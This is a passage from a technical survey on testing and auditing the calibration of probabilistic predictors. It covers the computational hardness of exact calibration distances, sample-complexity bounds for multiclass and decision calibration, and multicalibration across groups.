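Two bins are enough because the cutoff between them is random, even though errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. A slowly changing weight function is a mixture of step functions, each with a single cutoff, so if no cutoff reveals a large error, no slowly changing weight function can either. Hartline and colleagues use this to show that a version of their measure with absolute values instead of squares is between one third of the lower distance and three times it.

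The test works because a calibrated model tends to have a small ATB. Its errors are independent and average zero, so the expected square of their total is the sum of their variances. Each variance is at most 1/4, so the expected ATB is at most 1/(4n). A quantity that is never negative exceeds four times its average at most a quarter of the time, so a calibrated model has an ATB of at most 1/n with probability at least 3/4.

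If the lower distance is at least C/√n, where C is a constant the paper doesn't specify, the ATB exceeds 2/n with probability at least 3/4. An auditor can therefore pass a model that scores up to 1.5/n and fail one that scores higher. The margin of 1/(2n) on each side lets the auditor round the forecasts slightly and sort them into numbered slots, which takes a number of steps proportional to n instead of the n log n steps of ordinary sorting.

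### What a pass and a fail guarantee

The 60/80/95 model passes this test on its 200 answers, since 0.0038 is below the limit of 0.0075. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the ATB would stay the same but the limit would fall to 0.0015 and the model would fail, so a pass means little unless the number of cases is also given.

A pass is evidence that the lower distance is below some ε. If it were ε or more, the test by Hu and colleagues would pass the model with probability at most 1/3. This guarantee covers only cases drawn independently from the same source, and it doesn't limit the ECE. The 49/51 model may pass any test with ε above 0.01, despite its ECE of 0.51. Because the pairs don't determine the true distance, a lower distance just under 0.01 guarantees only that the true distance is below 0.4.

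A fail is evidence against perfect calibration, because a perfectly calibrated source rarely fails, but it doesn't show that the error is large enough to matter. Suppose a model always says 80% and is right 79% of the time. Its ATB is 0.0001 wherever the cutoff falls, so in a sample with exactly those proportions it fails once there are more than 15,000 cases. An auditor with 100,000 labelled answers would reject it for an error of one percentage point.

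An auditor who accepts small errors needs a tolerant test, which must pass every source with a lower distance of at most ε₂ and fail every source with a lower distance of at least ε₁. The nearly linear algorithm by Hu and colleagues can do this if ε₁ is more than four times ε₂. The factor of four arises because the algorithm uses the smooth calibration error instead of the lower distance, and each can be up to twice the other.

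For closer thresholds, they use a slower method that approximates the lower distance directly in about n log n/(ε₁ − ε₂)² steps. It can also need fewer cases. To pass models within 0.01 of calibration and fail those at 0.05 or more, the fast method needs a number of cases proportional to 1/(0.05 − 4 × 0.01)² = 10,000. The slower one needs a number proportional to 1/(0.05 − 0.01)² = 625, although the two constants of proportionality may differ.

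## Which checks on yes-or-no predictions are hard?

The fast tests for yes-or-no predictions work from a sample, allow a margin of error and measure the lower distance, which lets a single case be split between two forecasts. Without these allowances, some checks become intractable. The hardness comes from the problems of counting the solutions of a formula and dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, not from PPAD. As far as anyone knows, a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would help with neither problem.

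### Certifying a program exactly

Suppose an auditor has a predictor's code and wants to certify that the predictor is perfectly calibrated over all possible inputs. Each input is a string of v bits, all 2^v strings are equally likely, and the event happens exactly when the input satisfies a fixed Boolean formula. The predictor gives a probability of one half for every input, so it is perfectly calibrated exactly when half of all strings satisfy the formula.

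With three variables, the auditor can list all eight assignments. Five of them satisfy "a or (b and c)", so the event happens 62.5% of the time and the predictor is off by 12.5 points. Four satisfy "a or (b and not b)", so the predictor is perfectly calibrated for that formula.

These two formulas also show why the general problem is hard. Take any formula ψ with v variables, add a new variable a, and let "a or ψ" determine the truth. All 2^v assignments with a true satisfy the new formula, as do any assignments with a false that satisfy ψ. The total is exactly half of the 2^(v+1) assignments if ψ is unsatisfiable, and more than half otherwise. A fast way to certify this predictor would therefore decide whether any formula is unsatisfiable, so exact certification is coNP-hard.

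Choosing another measure of error would not help, because the expected calibration error, the distance from calibration and the smooth calibration error are all equal for a predictor that states only one number. Each is the difference between that number and the frequency of the event.

The problem is probably harder than coNP. Questions about whether a count exactly equals a given number make up a class called C₌P, which contains coNP. *Positivity of the symmetric group characters* (2022) states the known result that the two classes can be equal only if the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built on NP, collapses to its second level, which most theorists doubt. So for formulas in general, there is probably no short proof either that the predictor is calibrated or that it isn't.

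An exact count no longer needs exponential time, at least when ψ is a 3-SAT formula. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments in 2^o(v) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than v. This is still far from polynomial time. OpenAI's algorithm also counts assignments, but Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

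### Allowing a tolerance

The difficulty disappears if the auditor accepts a small error. The auditor can draw n random inputs, evaluate the formula on each, and record how often the event happens. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this observed frequency can be from the true one:

probability of an error of t or more ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For a tolerance of t = 0.02 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

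n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²) = 3.689/0.0008 ≈ 4,600.

If the event happens on 50.5% of these inputs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its true frequency is between 48.5% and 52.5%. About 18,000 inputs would reduce the chance of a wrong statement to one in a million.

The sample size needed doesn't depend on the number of variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments, and a sample of 4,600 is enough. However, the sample cannot detect a tiny error. If ψ has 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, the event happens with probability 1/2 + 2^(−101), so the predictor is off by about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Finding an error of that size by sampling would take around 2^202 draws, far more than trying every assignment. Certifying this predictor exactly is hard only because it requires ruling out errors too small for any user to notice.

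### Computing the exact distance from a full table

Qiao considers an auditor who has complete information, in the form of a table of N inputs that lists each one's weight (its probability of being drawn), the model's forecast and the true probability of the event. The auditor can easily decide whether the distance from calibration is zero by sorting the inputs by forecast and comparing each forecast with the weighted average of the true probabilities for the inputs that received it. The always-one-half predictor was hard to certify because the auditor had only a formula, whose table would have 2^v rows.

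If the distance isn't zero, computing it exactly means searching through the ways of dividing the inputs into groups. Each grouping produces a calibrated predictor, which gives every input the average true probability of its group. Every calibrated predictor arises this way, so the distance is the smallest average change in the predictions that any grouping requires. Twenty inputs have about 5 × 10^13 possible groupings.

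The search is manageable when all inputs have the same weight and every outcome is certain. If a repair moves the lower-forecast input of two false inputs to the higher destination, swapping their destinations leaves every group's average unchanged and doesn't increase the total change. The same is true of two true inputs. So the auditor can sort the false and true inputs separately by forecast, and assume that the group with the highest forecast takes the top few from each list, the next group takes the next few, and so on.

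Qiao's algorithm uses dynamic programming to find such a grouping with the smallest total change to the predictions. For each pair of numbers i and j, it considers the i false inputs and the j true inputs with the lowest predictions. It finds the smallest change needed for these inputs by trying every possible top group and looking up the result for the rest. There are at most about N² pairs, each with at most about N² top groups, so the algorithm takes O(N⁴) steps. For 1,000 inputs, half of them true, there are about 16 billion combinations, which is feasible.

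A finished transcript meets both conditions. Weights become unequal when, for example, an auditor counts each question in proportion to how often users ask it. Outcomes become uncertain, or "noisy", if the model answers the same question correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Either change breaks the swapping argument, and Qiao proves that either one alone makes the exact distance NP-hard to compute:

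| Inputs | Exact distance | Distance to within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, certain outcomes | O(N⁴) | O(N⁴) |
| Equal weights, noisy outcomes | NP-hard | N^O(1/ε) |
| Unequal weights | NP-hard | (N/ε)^O(1/ε) |

### Hiding a partition problem in a predictor

The proof for unequal weights turns a problem about sums into a predictor. Partition is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two parts with equal sums. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 can (2 + 3 = 5), while 3, 3 and 4 cannot. Qiao's construction handles any target sum, and for Partition it gives the following inputs, where S is the sum of the list:

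| Input | Forecast | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | false | 3/16 |
| B | 1/2 | true | 5/16 |
| C | 2/3 | true | 1/4 |
| One for each number a in the list | 2/3 | false | a/(4S) |

The number inputs have a total weight of 1/4. The average forecast is 7/12 and the event happens with probability 9/16, so any calibrated predictor must differ from this one by at least 7/12 − 9/16 = 1/48 on average.

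If some of the numbers add up to S/2, a repair can reach this minimum. It changes the predictions for the corresponding inputs, which have a total weight of 1/8, from 2/3 to 1/2. The group at 1/2 then has weight 5/16 for each outcome, and the group at 2/3 has weight 1/4 true and 1/8 false, so both groups are calibrated. The average change is 1/8 × 1/6 = 1/48.

Conversely, a repair that costs only 1/48 reveals such a set of numbers. Qiao shows this with calculus, but counting the false weight is enough:

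1. The forecasts must fall by 1/48 on average, so a repair with a total cost of 1/48 cannot raise any of them.
2. B's forecast ends at 1/2 or lower, so its group needs at least as much false weight as true weight, which is at least 5/16.
3. C's forecast ends at 2/3 or lower, so its group needs at least half as much false weight as true weight, which is at least 1/8.
4. B and C cannot share a group. Their forecast would be at most 1/2, which would require a false weight of 9/16, and the total false weight is only 7/16.
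5. The two groups together need at least 5/16 + 1/8 = 7/16, which is all the false weight there is. So C's group contains a false weight of exactly 1/8.
6. A weighs 3/16, which is too much for C's group. The 1/8 must therefore come from number inputs, and those numbers add up to S/2.

The distance is therefore 1/48 if and only if the list can be divided equally. For 2, 3 and 5, which can be divided equally, it is 1/48, or about 0.021. For 3, 3 and 4, which cannot, the smallest repair moves only the input for 4, and the distance is 1/24, or about 0.042.

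When the outcomes are noisy and the weights are equal, Qiao encodes the numbers in the true probabilities instead. The event happens with probability 1/2 + a/S on the input for the number a. Repairing the forecasts requires raising them slightly on half of these inputs, and the repair is as small as possible only if the numbers for those inputs add up to S/2.

Partition is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If S is small, a computer can list all the possible sums of the numbers in about S steps per number. So the first reduction doesn't show that the distance is hard to compute when the weights have only a few digits.

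The hardness also depends on giving each input a single forecast, whatever its weight. If a question has a weight of 3,000 because 3,000 users asked it, a repair might be allowed to give different forecasts to different copies. Wang and Yang point out that the hardness result does not automatically cover this case. Their method uses only the number of true and false cases at each forecast, and it runs in time polynomial in the number of digits in those counts. For T cases and m different forecasts, it finds a calibrated repair whose average change exceeds the minimum by at most m/T, plus an error the user can make as small as desired.

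### Why a large distance is harder to prove than a small one

To prove that a predictor is close to calibrated, it is enough to present a calibrated predictor that is close to it. Anyone can then check that the example is calibrated and calculate its average difference from the original. Proving that the distance is greater than some value γ requires showing that no grouping gives a calibrated predictor within γ. Qiao notes that deciding whether the distance is at most γ is NP-complete, so deciding whether it is greater than γ is coNP-complete. Unless NP = coNP, there is not always a short proof that the distance is greater than γ.

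Weaker lower bounds can have short proofs. In the example, comparing the average forecast with the frequency of the event proves that the distance is at least 1/48. A weight function that produces a large smooth calibration error gives the same kind of evidence. But these arguments would still hold if inputs could be split, and splitting the input for 4 or one of the inputs for 3 is enough to reach 1/48. So they cannot prove that the distance for 3, 3 and 4 is 1/24. For hundreds of long numbers, nobody knows a general way to prove that no equal division exists without doing something close to a search.

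### Approximating the distance

The last column of Qiao's results shows that an approximate answer takes polynomial time for any fixed ε. The algorithm for the general case reduces the number of groupings it has to consider:

1. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into about 1/ε intervals. If a calibrated predictor uses several forecasts in one interval, replacing them with their average keeps it calibrated and moves no forecast by more than the interval's width. So there is always a nearly optimal repair with only about 1/ε groups.
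2. It rounds the weights to multiples of about ε/N, which changes the cost of any grouping only slightly.
3. It goes through the inputs one at a time and tries each in every group. It doesn't need to remember which inputs went where, only the total true weight and the total false weight in each group, along with the lowest cost of reaching those totals.

The penalty for moving an input depends on its group's final average, which isn't known until every input has a group. The algorithm uses the midpoint of the group's interval instead, and at the end it keeps only the groupings in which each average falls inside its group's interval.

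The method tracks about 2/ε totals, each with around N/ε possible values, so it takes (N/ε)^O(1/ε) steps. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, with the hidden constants set to 1, that is 10^40 steps. The approximate problem is therefore not NP-hard for a fixed ε (unless P = NP), but nobody could run the method at that size. Qiao leaves open whether some algorithm runs in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε.

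### Estimating the distance from a sample

An auditor rarely has the full table, so Qiao also considers one who draws n labelled cases and can tell when an input repeats. The natural estimate of the distance from calibration is its exact value within the sample.

About 1/ε³ cases are enough to keep this estimate from exceeding the true distance by more than ε, with 99% probability, however many inputs there are. This is because the closest calibrated predictor's forecasts can be merged into k values with an error of at most 1/k. Each value then covers about n/k of the n cases, so the observed frequency is typically off by about √(k/n). The two errors balance when k is about n^(1/3), which makes each about 1/n^(1/3). Ignoring constants, a thousand cases give a margin of 0.1 and a million give 0.01.

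The rate cannot be improved for this estimate. Qiao takes k equally common inputs whose true probabilities are evenly spaced between 1/3 and 2/3, and a predictor that states each probability exactly, so its true distance is zero. But in a sample of k³ cases, most observed frequencies differ from the forecasts by around 1/k, which is about the gap between neighbouring forecasts, so the sample's distance is also around 1/k.

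Avoiding an underestimate can take far more data. Qiao compares two populations in which the forecasts are the same:

- One input, with a weight of 1/4, has a forecast of 1/3. Another, also with a weight of 1/4, has a forecast of 2/3. The event happens half the time on each.
- The remaining weight of 1/2 is spread evenly over a large number of inputs, all with a forecast of 1/2.

In the "pure" population, the event also happens half the time on each of the many inputs. Every true probability is then 1/2, so the only calibrated predictor assigns 1/2 to every input, and the distance is 2 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/12.

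In the "mixed" population, a coin toss has fixed each of the many inputs as always true or always false. A repair can leave the existing forecasts of 1/3 and 2/3 unchanged. It lowers the forecasts for false inputs with a total weight of 1/8 to 1/3 and raises those for true inputs with the same total weight to 2/3, which makes the groups at 1/3 and 2/3 calibrated. The remaining forecasts stay close to 1/2. The distance is at most about 2 × 1/8 × 1/6 = 1/24, half as much as in the pure population.

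Until an input repeats, samples from the two populations look exactly alike, because the outcome for each new input looks like a fair coin toss. With a million inputs, the auditor has to draw about 2,800 cases to expect one repeat. An auditor who could choose an input and ask for several independent outcomes would quickly tell the populations apart, but random draws don't allow this.

The number of draws needed to see a repeat generally grows like √N. If the example is confined to a share of the population of order ε, the two distances differ by about ε and repeats become rarer. Estimating the distance to within ε in both directions therefore takes at least order √N/ε cases. Order N/ε² cases are enough, because the auditor can then learn the whole distribution. Qiao does not determine where the true requirement lies between these limits. Neither limit depends on computing time, so even a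 fast algorithm for every problem in NP would not lower them.

### The upper distance

Computing the upper distance, which allows only recodings of the stated numbers, is also NP-hard. The proof modifies the Partition construction by giving every input a slightly different forecast. Any grouping of the inputs is then also a recoding of the numbers, so the upper distance equals the true one. If the changes to the forecasts are small enough, there is still a gap between the distances for lists that can be divided equally and the distances for lists that cannot.

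Using pairs of forecasts and outcomes to estimate the upper distance runs into the same problem of repeats. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, independently of Qiao but with a similar argument. In a version of their example, a model spreads its forecasts of 49% and 51% over m nearly identical numbers. In one population, the event happens half the time after each number, and the upper distance is still about 0.01.

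In the other population, the event always happens after about 2% of the forecasts near 49%, and it happens 49% of the time after the rest. Near 51%, it never happens after about 2% of the forecasts, and it happens 51% of the time after the rest. A recoding can move both exceptional groups to 50% and leave the other forecasts almost unchanged, so the upper distance is only about 0.0002. But the auditor can't tell which forecasts are exceptional without seeing some forecasts more than once.

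Gopalan and colleagues conclude that distinguishing such populations takes at least on the order of √m cases. This obstacle is weaker than the one for the true distance, which no number of forecast-outcome pairs can determine. It also disappears when a model rounds its forecasts. A model that states only multiples of 10%, for example, must repeat a forecast within 12 cases.

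## What happens with many possible answers or many groups?

The fast tests for yes-or-no predictions work because all the forecasts lie on a single line from 0 to 1, so an auditor soon sees several that are close together. With d outcomes, there are many more possible forecasts:

| Outcomes, d | Forecasts in multiples of 10% | Forecasts in multiples of 1/(5d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 23,751 |
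| 20 | 20,030,010 | about 5 × 10^21 |

The numbers in the middle column grow fast, but only polynomially in d, because the grid is fixed, as Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*. But a fixed grid also becomes cruder as d grows. If 20 outcomes are equally likely, each has a probability of 5%. The closest forecast in multiples of 10% gives ten outcomes 10% each and the other ten 0%, which changes the probabilities by a total of 1 out of a possible 2. In the last column, the spacing shrinks as d grows to keep rounding from changing any forecast by more than 0.1 in total. With precision held constant in this way, the number of forecasts grows exponentially with d.

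### Why full calibration takes exponentially many cases

For forecasts over d outcomes, Gopalan and colleagues proved that testing the calibration of the whole distribution takes at least (c/ε)^((d−1)/2) labelled cases when d is large, for some constant c. The tester's task is the same as for yes-or-no events, and the distance is still the lower distance from calibration, but it now adds up the changes to all d probabilities.

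The proof uses the same idea as Qiao's lower bound, but here it is the forecasts that rarely repeat. Suppose there are 20 possible outcomes, and for each case a model picks ten of them and gives each a 10% chance. There are 184,756 ways to pick the ten, and the model uses them all equally often. Compare two populations:

- In the calibrated population, the outcome is a fresh random draw from the ten outcomes that the model picked.
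- In the miscalibrated population, each set of ten has one fixed outcome, which was drawn at random from the set once and for all. Whenever the model picks that set, an outcome with a stated chance of 10% is certain to happen.

An auditor can't tell the two populations apart until a forecast repeats, and has to draw about 600 cases to expect one repeat. That number rises to about 525,000 if the model instead gives 5% to each of 20 out of 40 outcomes, and to about 4 × 10^14 if it gives 2% to each of 50 out of 100.

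The forecasts also have to be far apart, because a repair could merge nearby forecasts by changing them only slightly, and their errors might then cancel. In the 20-outcome example, any two forecasts differ by at least 0.2 in total, which makes the distance from calibration at least 0.045. For larger d, the proof uses only forecasts that are at least a fixed distance apart, of which there are still exponentially many.

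This lower bound holds no matter how much computing power the auditor has. It applies to testing the source of the forecasts, so a finished transcript can still be scored quickly.

### An error measure that needs fewer cases

Bairaktari and Nguyen avoid the exponential growth by combining the errors differently. For each grid cell and each outcome, they multiply the gap between forecast and frequency by the cell's share of the cases. They then raise these products to a power p, add them up and take the p-th root. With p = 1, the result is the expected calibration error, summed over all outcomes. As p grows, the largest errors count for more, and in the limit only the largest counts.

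For every p above 1, their algorithm can repair any predictor using a number of cases that grows only logarithmically with d, while hardly increasing the squared error. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the repair takes about 4/ε⁴ cases at p = 2, or 40,000 for ε = 0.1. The number rises steeply as p approaches 1, reaching about 10^28 at p = 1.1 for the same ε, and the result doesn't cover p = 1.

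Checking is easier under this measure because it gives little weight to errors spread thinly over many forecasts. In the miscalibrated population with 20 outcomes, the expected calibration error is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. With p = 2, the error is only about 0.002, because each forecast covers so few of the cases. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on this measure even if every forecast is badly wrong.

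### Checking less than the whole distribution

An auditor can also test for a weaker kind of calibration. Checking only the top answer, or each outcome separately, reduces the problem to one or more yes-or-no checks, for which fast tests exist. But users often need the probability of a set of outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know whether an image shows an animal. In the made-up numbers below, the four kinds of image are equally common, and each list gives the percentages for cat, dog, car and bus.

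| Image | Forecast | Actual frequency | Animal, forecast | Animal, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 40, 10, 40, 10 | 30, 10, 40, 20 | 50% | 40% |
| C | 10, 40, 10, 40 | 10, 30, 20, 40 | 50% | 40% |
| D | 10, 10, 40, 40 | 10, 10, 40, 40 | 20% | 20% |

A model can be perfectly calibrated on each outcome separately but miscalibrated on combinations of outcomes. For example, suppose it gives "cat" a 40% chance on image groups A and B, and 40% of those images show cats. Its probabilities for "dog" are calibrated too. But among the images where it gives cats and dogs a total of 80%, every image shows one or the other.

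An auditor can check a set of outcomes, such as "cat or dog", as a single yes-or-no event. But 20 outcomes can be grouped into about a million different sets, and 1,000 outcomes, a realistic number for an image classifier, into about 10^301.

Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, covers all these sets and more. In the simplest case, a user chooses between two actions, and the loss depends on the action and the outcome. A user who trusts the forecast takes the first action when a weighted sum of the probabilities exceeds a cutoff, and the second otherwise. For example, a doctor might treat a patient if twice the probability of one disease plus the probability of another is above 60%. The forecasts on one side of the cutoff form a halfspace. Decision calibration requires the average forecast on each side to match the actual frequencies on that side, for every choice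 of weights and cutoff.

The number of labelled cases this takes is only polynomial in d, but it is hard to find the weights and cutoff that reveal an error.

### Auditing as a learning problem

Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best rule in a given class, without assuming that any rule in the class is right. Gopalan and colleagues proved that auditing and agnostic learning are essentially equivalent, in that an efficient algorithm for either gives one for the other. If the error is large, their auditor must return a witness, which is a weight function that exposes a substantial part of the error. An engineer can use the witness to repair the forecasts.

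An auditor who has a learning algorithm can use it as follows:

1. For each case, toss a coin. On heads, record the actual outcome and label it "real". On tails, draw an outcome from the model's forecast and label it "simulated".
2. For each possible outcome, such as "cat", collect the cases with that recorded outcome and train the learner to predict the label from the forecast.
3. If the learner finds a rule that beats guessing, use the rule as a witness. When the model is calibrated, no such rule exists, because real and simulated cats are equally common after every forecast.

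The opposite reduction turns a learning problem into a set of forecasts and outcomes. Each case in the learning problem has a list of features x, scaled to add up to 1, and a label of + or −. The reduction makes a forecast by averaging x with two other forecasts, one certain of outcome 1 and one certain of outcome 2. For example, (20%, 20%, 60%) becomes (40%, 40%, 20%). It then draws the actual outcome from a shifted version of this forecast, moving 33⅓ percentage points from outcome 2 to outcome 1 if the label is +, and from outcome 1 to outcome 2 if it is −.

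If x does not help to predict the label, and the two labels are equally common, the shifts cancel and the forecasts are calibrated. If x does help, the forecasts are miscalibrated in a way that depends on x. Given a witness to this miscalibration, subtracting its weight for outcome 2 from its weight for outcome 1 gives a rule for predicting the label.

### Why halfspaces are hard to learn

Any proof that halfspaces are hard to learn therefore also shows that auditing is hard. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) gives such a proof, based on an assumption about random equations. It implies that even if some halfspace predicts 99% of the labels correctly, a polynomial-time learner may do barely better than chance. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time auditor can reliably find a useful witness against decision calibration, even for some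 models with an error close to 1/3.

The assumption concerns t-XOR systems, in which each equation contains t of N yes-or-no variables and specifies whether the number of true ones is even or odd. If the equations are random and far outnumber the variables, no assignment satisfies much more than half of them. The task is to distinguish such systems from those in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations. As in learning with errors, ordinary algebra fails even when only a small share of the equations are wrong, because each step combines equations and accumulates their errors.

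Halfspaces are relevant because a sum can determine a parity. If +1 stands for false and −1 for true, the product of the t values is +1 when an even number of variables are true. With four variables, a sum of 4, 0 or −4 means the product is +1, and a sum of 2 or −2 means it is −1. In most equations the sum is fairly close to zero, so a polynomial of moderate degree in the sum gives the right product. Expanding this polynomial produces a weighted sum of features that describe which variables the equation contains. Some halfspace therefore predicts nearly all the answers in a nearly satisfiable system. No halfspace does much better than chance on a random system.

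### Has the assumption survived 2026?

Daniely assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this task with about N^(c√t log t) equations, for some constant c. The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis don't contradict this assumption, because they take far more than polynomial time.

*A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) surveys the attacks on such systems. When the share of wrong equations is constant, as in Daniely's assumption, the efficient methods need about N^(t/2) equations. With that many equations, some two are likely to contain exactly the same variables, and comparing such pairs reveals whether the answers are random. For large t, this is far more equations than the assumption allows. The paper also gives an algorithm that works with fewer equations, but only if the share of wrong equations shrinks as an inverse power of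 N.

None of these algorithms refutes the assumption, but some of the evidence for it has become weaker. Lower bounds for sum-of-squares, a powerful general method for proving that a system has no good solution, suggest that the task is hard below N^(t/2) equations. Bangachev notes that a 2026 algorithm for a related problem, learning parity with noise, does better than the known bounds of this kind. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) disproves a related conjecture that a system is hard whenever its equations are spread well enough over the variables. Its counterexamples are specially built systems, not random ones.

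Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, derives the hardness of learning halfspaces from a second assumption, that problems such as finding short vectors in a lattice are hard. Faster algorithms for lattice problems also appeared in 2026. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives one for learning with errors, but its running time is still close to exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reports that an AI system found a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for more structured versions of that problem. Neither result is a polynomial-time algorithm for the general lattice problems that Tiegel uses.

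### Replacing the sharp cutoff

Gopalan and colleagues make auditing easier by replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, much as weak calibration does for cells. In their projected smooth calibration, the weight for each outcome is φ(a₁v₁ + … + a_d v_d), where v₁ to v_d are the stated probabilities, a₁ to a_d lie between −1 and 1, and φ changes no faster than its input.

If the error is small for all such weights, the total probability the model gives to any set of outcomes is close to some perfectly calibrated yes-or-no forecast. The calibrated forecasts for different sets need not all come from one calibrated distribution. If the definition required them to, the exponential lower bound would apply.

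The auditing algorithm uses the fact that a polynomial of degree about 1/ε can approximate any gradual φ to within ε. With 20 outcomes, a polynomial of degree 10 has about 30 million terms, but the auditor doesn't have to write them out. To compare two forecasts, it multiplies the probabilities they give each outcome and adds the products to get s. It then measures how similar the forecasts are by computing 1 + s + s² + … up to the chosen degree.

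To find the weight for "cat" at a given forecast, the auditor multiplies each error for "cat" in the sample by the similarity between its forecast and the given one, adds up the results, and rescales the total. A positive weight means that the model has tended to underestimate the probability of "cat" in similar forecasts.

The method needs d^O(1/ε) cases and similar time, which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. With the hidden constant set to 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^13 cases for 20 outcomes and 10^30 for 1,000. Halving ε squares these numbers. Under a version of the XOR assumption, the exponent must grow almost as fast as log(1/ε), so no algorithm is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The best possible exponent may lie anywhere between this lower bound and 1/ε.

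The price of each check depends on what it covers:

| Check | What it covers | Labelled cases | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | The most likely outcome | Independent of d | Fast |
| Class by class | Each outcome separately | Grows like log d | Fast |
| Projected smooth | Every set of outcomes, with gradual weights | d^O(1/ε) for the known method | d^O(1/ε) |
| Decision, two actions | Every weighted sum and cutoff | Polynomial in d | More than polynomial, under the XOR assumption |
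| Full | The whole distribution | At least (c/ε)^((d−1)/2) | Limited by the data |

### Auditing on behalf of particular users

An auditor who knows what the user cares about doesn't need to search. In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) start with a utility function, which gives the user's payoff for each forecast and outcome. For each case, the auditor subtracts the payoff expected under the forecast from the payoff the user actually gets. The auditor then adds up these differences over the cases whose expected payoffs fall within an interval, and divides the sum by the number of all cases. The utility calibration error is the largest size this result reaches for any interval.

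To calculate the error, the auditor sorts the cases by expected payoff and keeps a running total of the discrepancies. The error is the difference between the highest and lowest running totals. In the image example, suppose the user gets 1 for an animal and 0 for a vehicle. The running total, as a share of all cases, is 0 after the images with an expected payoff of 20%, −0.05 after those with 50%, and 0 again after those with 80%, so the error is 0.05. The calculation takes about n log n steps plus the time to evaluate the forecasts and payoffs, and the number of cases needed for a given precision doesn't depend on d.

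The same approach works for a list of utilities whose length is polynomial in d. For all linear utilities, which give each outcome a fixed payoff, a number of cases roughly proportional to d is enough to estimate every user's error accurately. An auditor can then answer any user who comes forward. But finding the user with the largest error brings back the search problem, and Hegazy and colleagues cite the hardness results of Gopalan and colleagues as evidence that no efficient method exists. (They describe decision calibration as having exponential complexity, but the theorem rules out only polynomial time, and only under the XOR assumption.)

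An auditor can draw utilities at random and plot the distribution of errors instead of searching for the worst case. One study did this with 1,500 utilities on an image classifier with 1,000 outcomes. Among the repair methods, vector scaling did best for utilities based on the rank of the correct answer and worst for linear utilities, so a single score would have been misleading. If none of 1,500 random utilities has an error above some limit, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of utilities drawn the same way exceed that limit, though a real user's utility could still be among the exceptions.

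Auditing for many users can be impossible even with yes-or-no forecasts. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) measure how much a user could gain by adjusting a forecast before acting on it. Their measure is the largest gain over all adjustments in a fixed class of functions and all users whose losses stay within fixed bounds.

The number of cases an auditor needs depends on the VC dimension D of rules of the form "κ(forecast) is at least 1/2", which is the largest number of forecasts that the rules can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about D/ε² cases are enough, and any auditor needs at least on the order of √D cases.

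If κ can be any increasing function, every rule outputs "yes" above some cutoff and "no" below it. No such rule can output "yes" for 30% and "no" for 60%, so D is 1 and auditing is easy. If κ can be any function that changes no faster than the forecast, D is infinite, because for any finite list of forecasts, some κ lies just above 1/2 at whichever ones we choose and just below 1/2 at the others. No finite sample is therefore enough to audit against this class.

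The smooth calibration error uses equally gradual functions as weights, but it is easy to estimate because a tiny change in a weight has only a tiny effect on the error. When a user acts at a cutoff of 1/2, however, a tiny change in the adjusted forecast can change the action.

### Calibration within many groups

A model can also be calibrated overall but not for particular groups of cases. Suppose a model says it is 80% sure of every answer, and the four kinds of question below are equally common:

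| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 90% right | 70% right |
| Medicine | 70% right | 90% right |

The model is calibrated for law, medicine, English and Spanish, each considered separately. An auditor finds the errors only by checking subject and language together.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to cover such cases. It requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a given collection, even when groups overlap. For every stated probability p, the predicted event must occur in a fraction p of each group's cases that were given that probability.

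Checking a short, fixed list of groups is easy, because the auditor can calculate the error for each group in turn. With 1,000 groups and 10,000 cases, that takes about ten million additions. The list also requires some extra data, since one group in a thousand may look bad by chance. Suppose a model always states the same probability, and the auditor wants to estimate each group's error, multiplied by the group's share of the cases, to within two percentage points. As before, about 4,600 cases are enough for one group at 95% confidence, and Hoeffding's inequality gives about 13,000 for all 1,000 groups together. (Measuring the error within a small group to the same precision takes many more, because few of the cases belong to it.)

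Finding a group for which a model is miscalibrated, without a list of groups to check, is a learning problem. Suppose the model gives every answer a 50% chance of being right, and a rule uses each question's features to predict whether the answer will be right. If the rule predicts "right" for half the questions, and 60% of its predictions of each kind are correct, it splits the questions into one group where 60% of the answers are right and another where 40% are. The model is off by ten points in both. Conversely, any group with a success rate other than 50% gives a rule that beats guessing on that group. This is agnostic learning because the rule doesn't have to be perfect. If the model states several different probabilities, the auditor can look for a rule that predicts the outcome minus the forecast.

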